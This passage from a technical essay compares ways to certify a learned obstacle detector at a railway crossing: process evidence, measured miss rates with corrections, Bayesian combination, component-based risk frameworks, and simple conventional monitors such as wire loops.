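Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a developer's past successes justify in its next product. If all *n* earlier products made in the same way met their targets, and the assessor had no prior opinion, the probability that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. They consider the calculation optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and because most development methods don't have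 a documented record of success. They conclude that process evidence alone can support only modest claims.

A certifier who accepts a process claim for the crossing network might be approving a miss rate of 0.003 or 0.03. The railway could have avoided this uncertainty by testing. Ashmore (2014) makes a related argument for ordinary software in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He considers a measured reliability important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Standards are unlikely to require it because engineers can't measure it in every case, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

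### Combining a rate with corrections

Kläs and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by requiring two arguments, one for a measured rate and one for reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. At the crossing, the certifier would accept the network's rate because its upper limit is below 0.01. The team would still have to correct the trailer misses, because it knows what they have in common and can easily photograph more trailers. For the missed van, it would only need to record the miss and look for similar cases.

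Retraining takes time and computing, but it also does not have to interrupt protection, because the old network's evidence remains valid while that network stays in service. The railway can install the old network and run the retrained one on the same pictures without letting it control the signal. Meanwhile, signallers could check the cameras at crossings that many trailers use. The new network replaces the old one once it has passed its own test.

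Kläs and colleagues also permit a higher miss rate in testing if safeguards act while the system is running. In their stop-sign example, about 200 signs out of 100,000 lead to a dangerous miss, and a program that looks for doubtful answers flags 85 of them, or 42 per cent. Because the sample is small and they want 99.99 per cent confidence, they assume it catches only 30 per cent. This raises the permitted miss rate from 0.0015 to 0.0021. Checking the car's position, to detect when it has left the country where the developers tested it, raises the limit to 0.0025. If one label in a thousand may be wrong, the limit falls back to 0.0015.

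They refuse to count programs that detect unfamiliar images by more sophisticated methods, because measuring how well such a program works would require a representative sample of unfamiliar images, which nobody can collect. They still recommend using these programs as a last line of defence.

#### Development evidence as a starting point

Bayesian statistics can also combine the two kinds of evidence, by revising an initial degree of belief as evidence arrives. Zhao and colleagues base the initial belief on evidence from development, then revise it with failure-free operation. As a simplified version, suppose two assessors think that a network's miss rate is either 0.001, if the team did its work well, or 0.02, if it did not. Both assessors, shown in the next table, then see the network detect 100 obstacles in a row.

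| Initial belief that the team did well | Remaining chance that the miss rate is 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 90%, after a thorough review of development | 1.6% |
| 50%, without a review | 13% |

A good review makes the test more persuasive, but the result depends on an initial belief about the failure probability, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask assessors for only a limited statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below some value, and calculate with the least favourable belief that fits it. They warn that assuming at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, as Littlewood and Wright do, may give results that are too optimistic when failures are rare.

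Their published method assumes a frozen network in an unchanging environment, and they list updates to the network as an open problem. Littlewood and Strigini are also cautious about how much a combination can achieve. In one of their examples, a program must have an even chance of running for 10⁶ hours without failure, but the developers can test it for only 10³ hours. To conclude that the program meets the target, the assessor would essentially have to believe that it did before the test began.

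#### Dividing the claim among parts

Werling and colleagues want to avoid what they call the "Approval Trap", in which a manufacturer builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety only by driving it, which would take a large fleet many years. In their framework for BMW, engineers list the situations in which the car could do harm and design redundant systems for them. They estimate the uncertainties in each situation from experiments, road data and expert knowledge. A simulation then combines the estimates into a risk for the whole car, and further calculations show which estimates affect that risk most. The engineers keep monitoring the cars after release.

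The framework also covers ordinary faults in hardware and code, for which it keeps the usual development methods. A certifier who accepts it doesn't need to see millions of hours without an accident, but does have to trust the simulation, including how it models sensors that fail together.

The next table compares how the three approaches would treat the crossing detector.

| | Accept a measured rate | Require corrections | Combine the two |
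|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for release | Upper limit on the miss rate from an independent test | Careful development and no known fault left uncorrected | A sufficiently low miss rate and careful development |
| Miss found in testing | Counts towards the rate | Team finds the cause and corrects it | Counts towards the rate; team corrects causes it can identify |
| Miss found in service | Updates the estimate | Team corrects every unit; railway may withdraw them meanwhile | Updates the estimate and starts a search for similar misses |
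| Retraining | Optional, and costs a new test | Required after each miss, followed by a new test or review | New version runs beside the old one until it has its own evidence |
| Main danger | Precise figure based on wrong assumptions | No approval, or approval with an unknown miss rate | Disagreement about which corrections are reasonably practicable |

### Letting a simple monitor carry the claim

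A railway may also avoid the dispute for some obstacles with the kind of simple conventional check that Braband and Schäbe suggested. At the crossing, wire loops under the road can detect the metal in a vehicle. The railway could keep the signal red if either the loops or the network detects an obstacle. The loops contain no learned component, and engineers can calculate their failure probability as they did for the boiler trip.

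For vehicles, the certifier can then ignore the network's misses, because the loops still hold the train if the network fails to recognise a van or a trailer. The team can also retrain the network as often as it likes without collecting new evidence about vehicles, as long as the network can never turn the signal green while the loops detect a vehicle. A faulty version could stop trains unnecessarily but could not make the loops less safe.

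Zhao and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which a simpler classifier, which engineers can verify, takes over when the main network has low confidence in its answer. This gives less protection against confident errors than a monitor that checks every decision, because the simpler classifier doesn't take over when the network's confidence is high.

A simple monitor's main limitation is that it can check only what a simple device can detect. Wire loops don't detect a pedestrian, a fallen tree or a child on a plastic scooter. Suppose vehicles make up 80 per cent of obstacles and the loops miss 1 vehicle in 1,000. Those misses account for 0.0008 of the permitted 0.01, and the network must detect the other 20 per cent of obstacles. It can miss up to 4.6 per cent of these, since 0.2 × 0.046 + 0.0008 is 0.01. The team needs only 64 detections in a row to support that claim.

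The function would meet its target on average because the loops detect vehicles so well, but someone who fell on the crossing would face a miss rate of up to 4.6 per cent, nearly five times the limit for obstacles in general. To protect people equally well, the certifier would have to apply the limit of 0.01 to them separately. The team would then need 299 incidents with people on the track, which would take three years to collect even if all 100 of the other incidents each year involved people.
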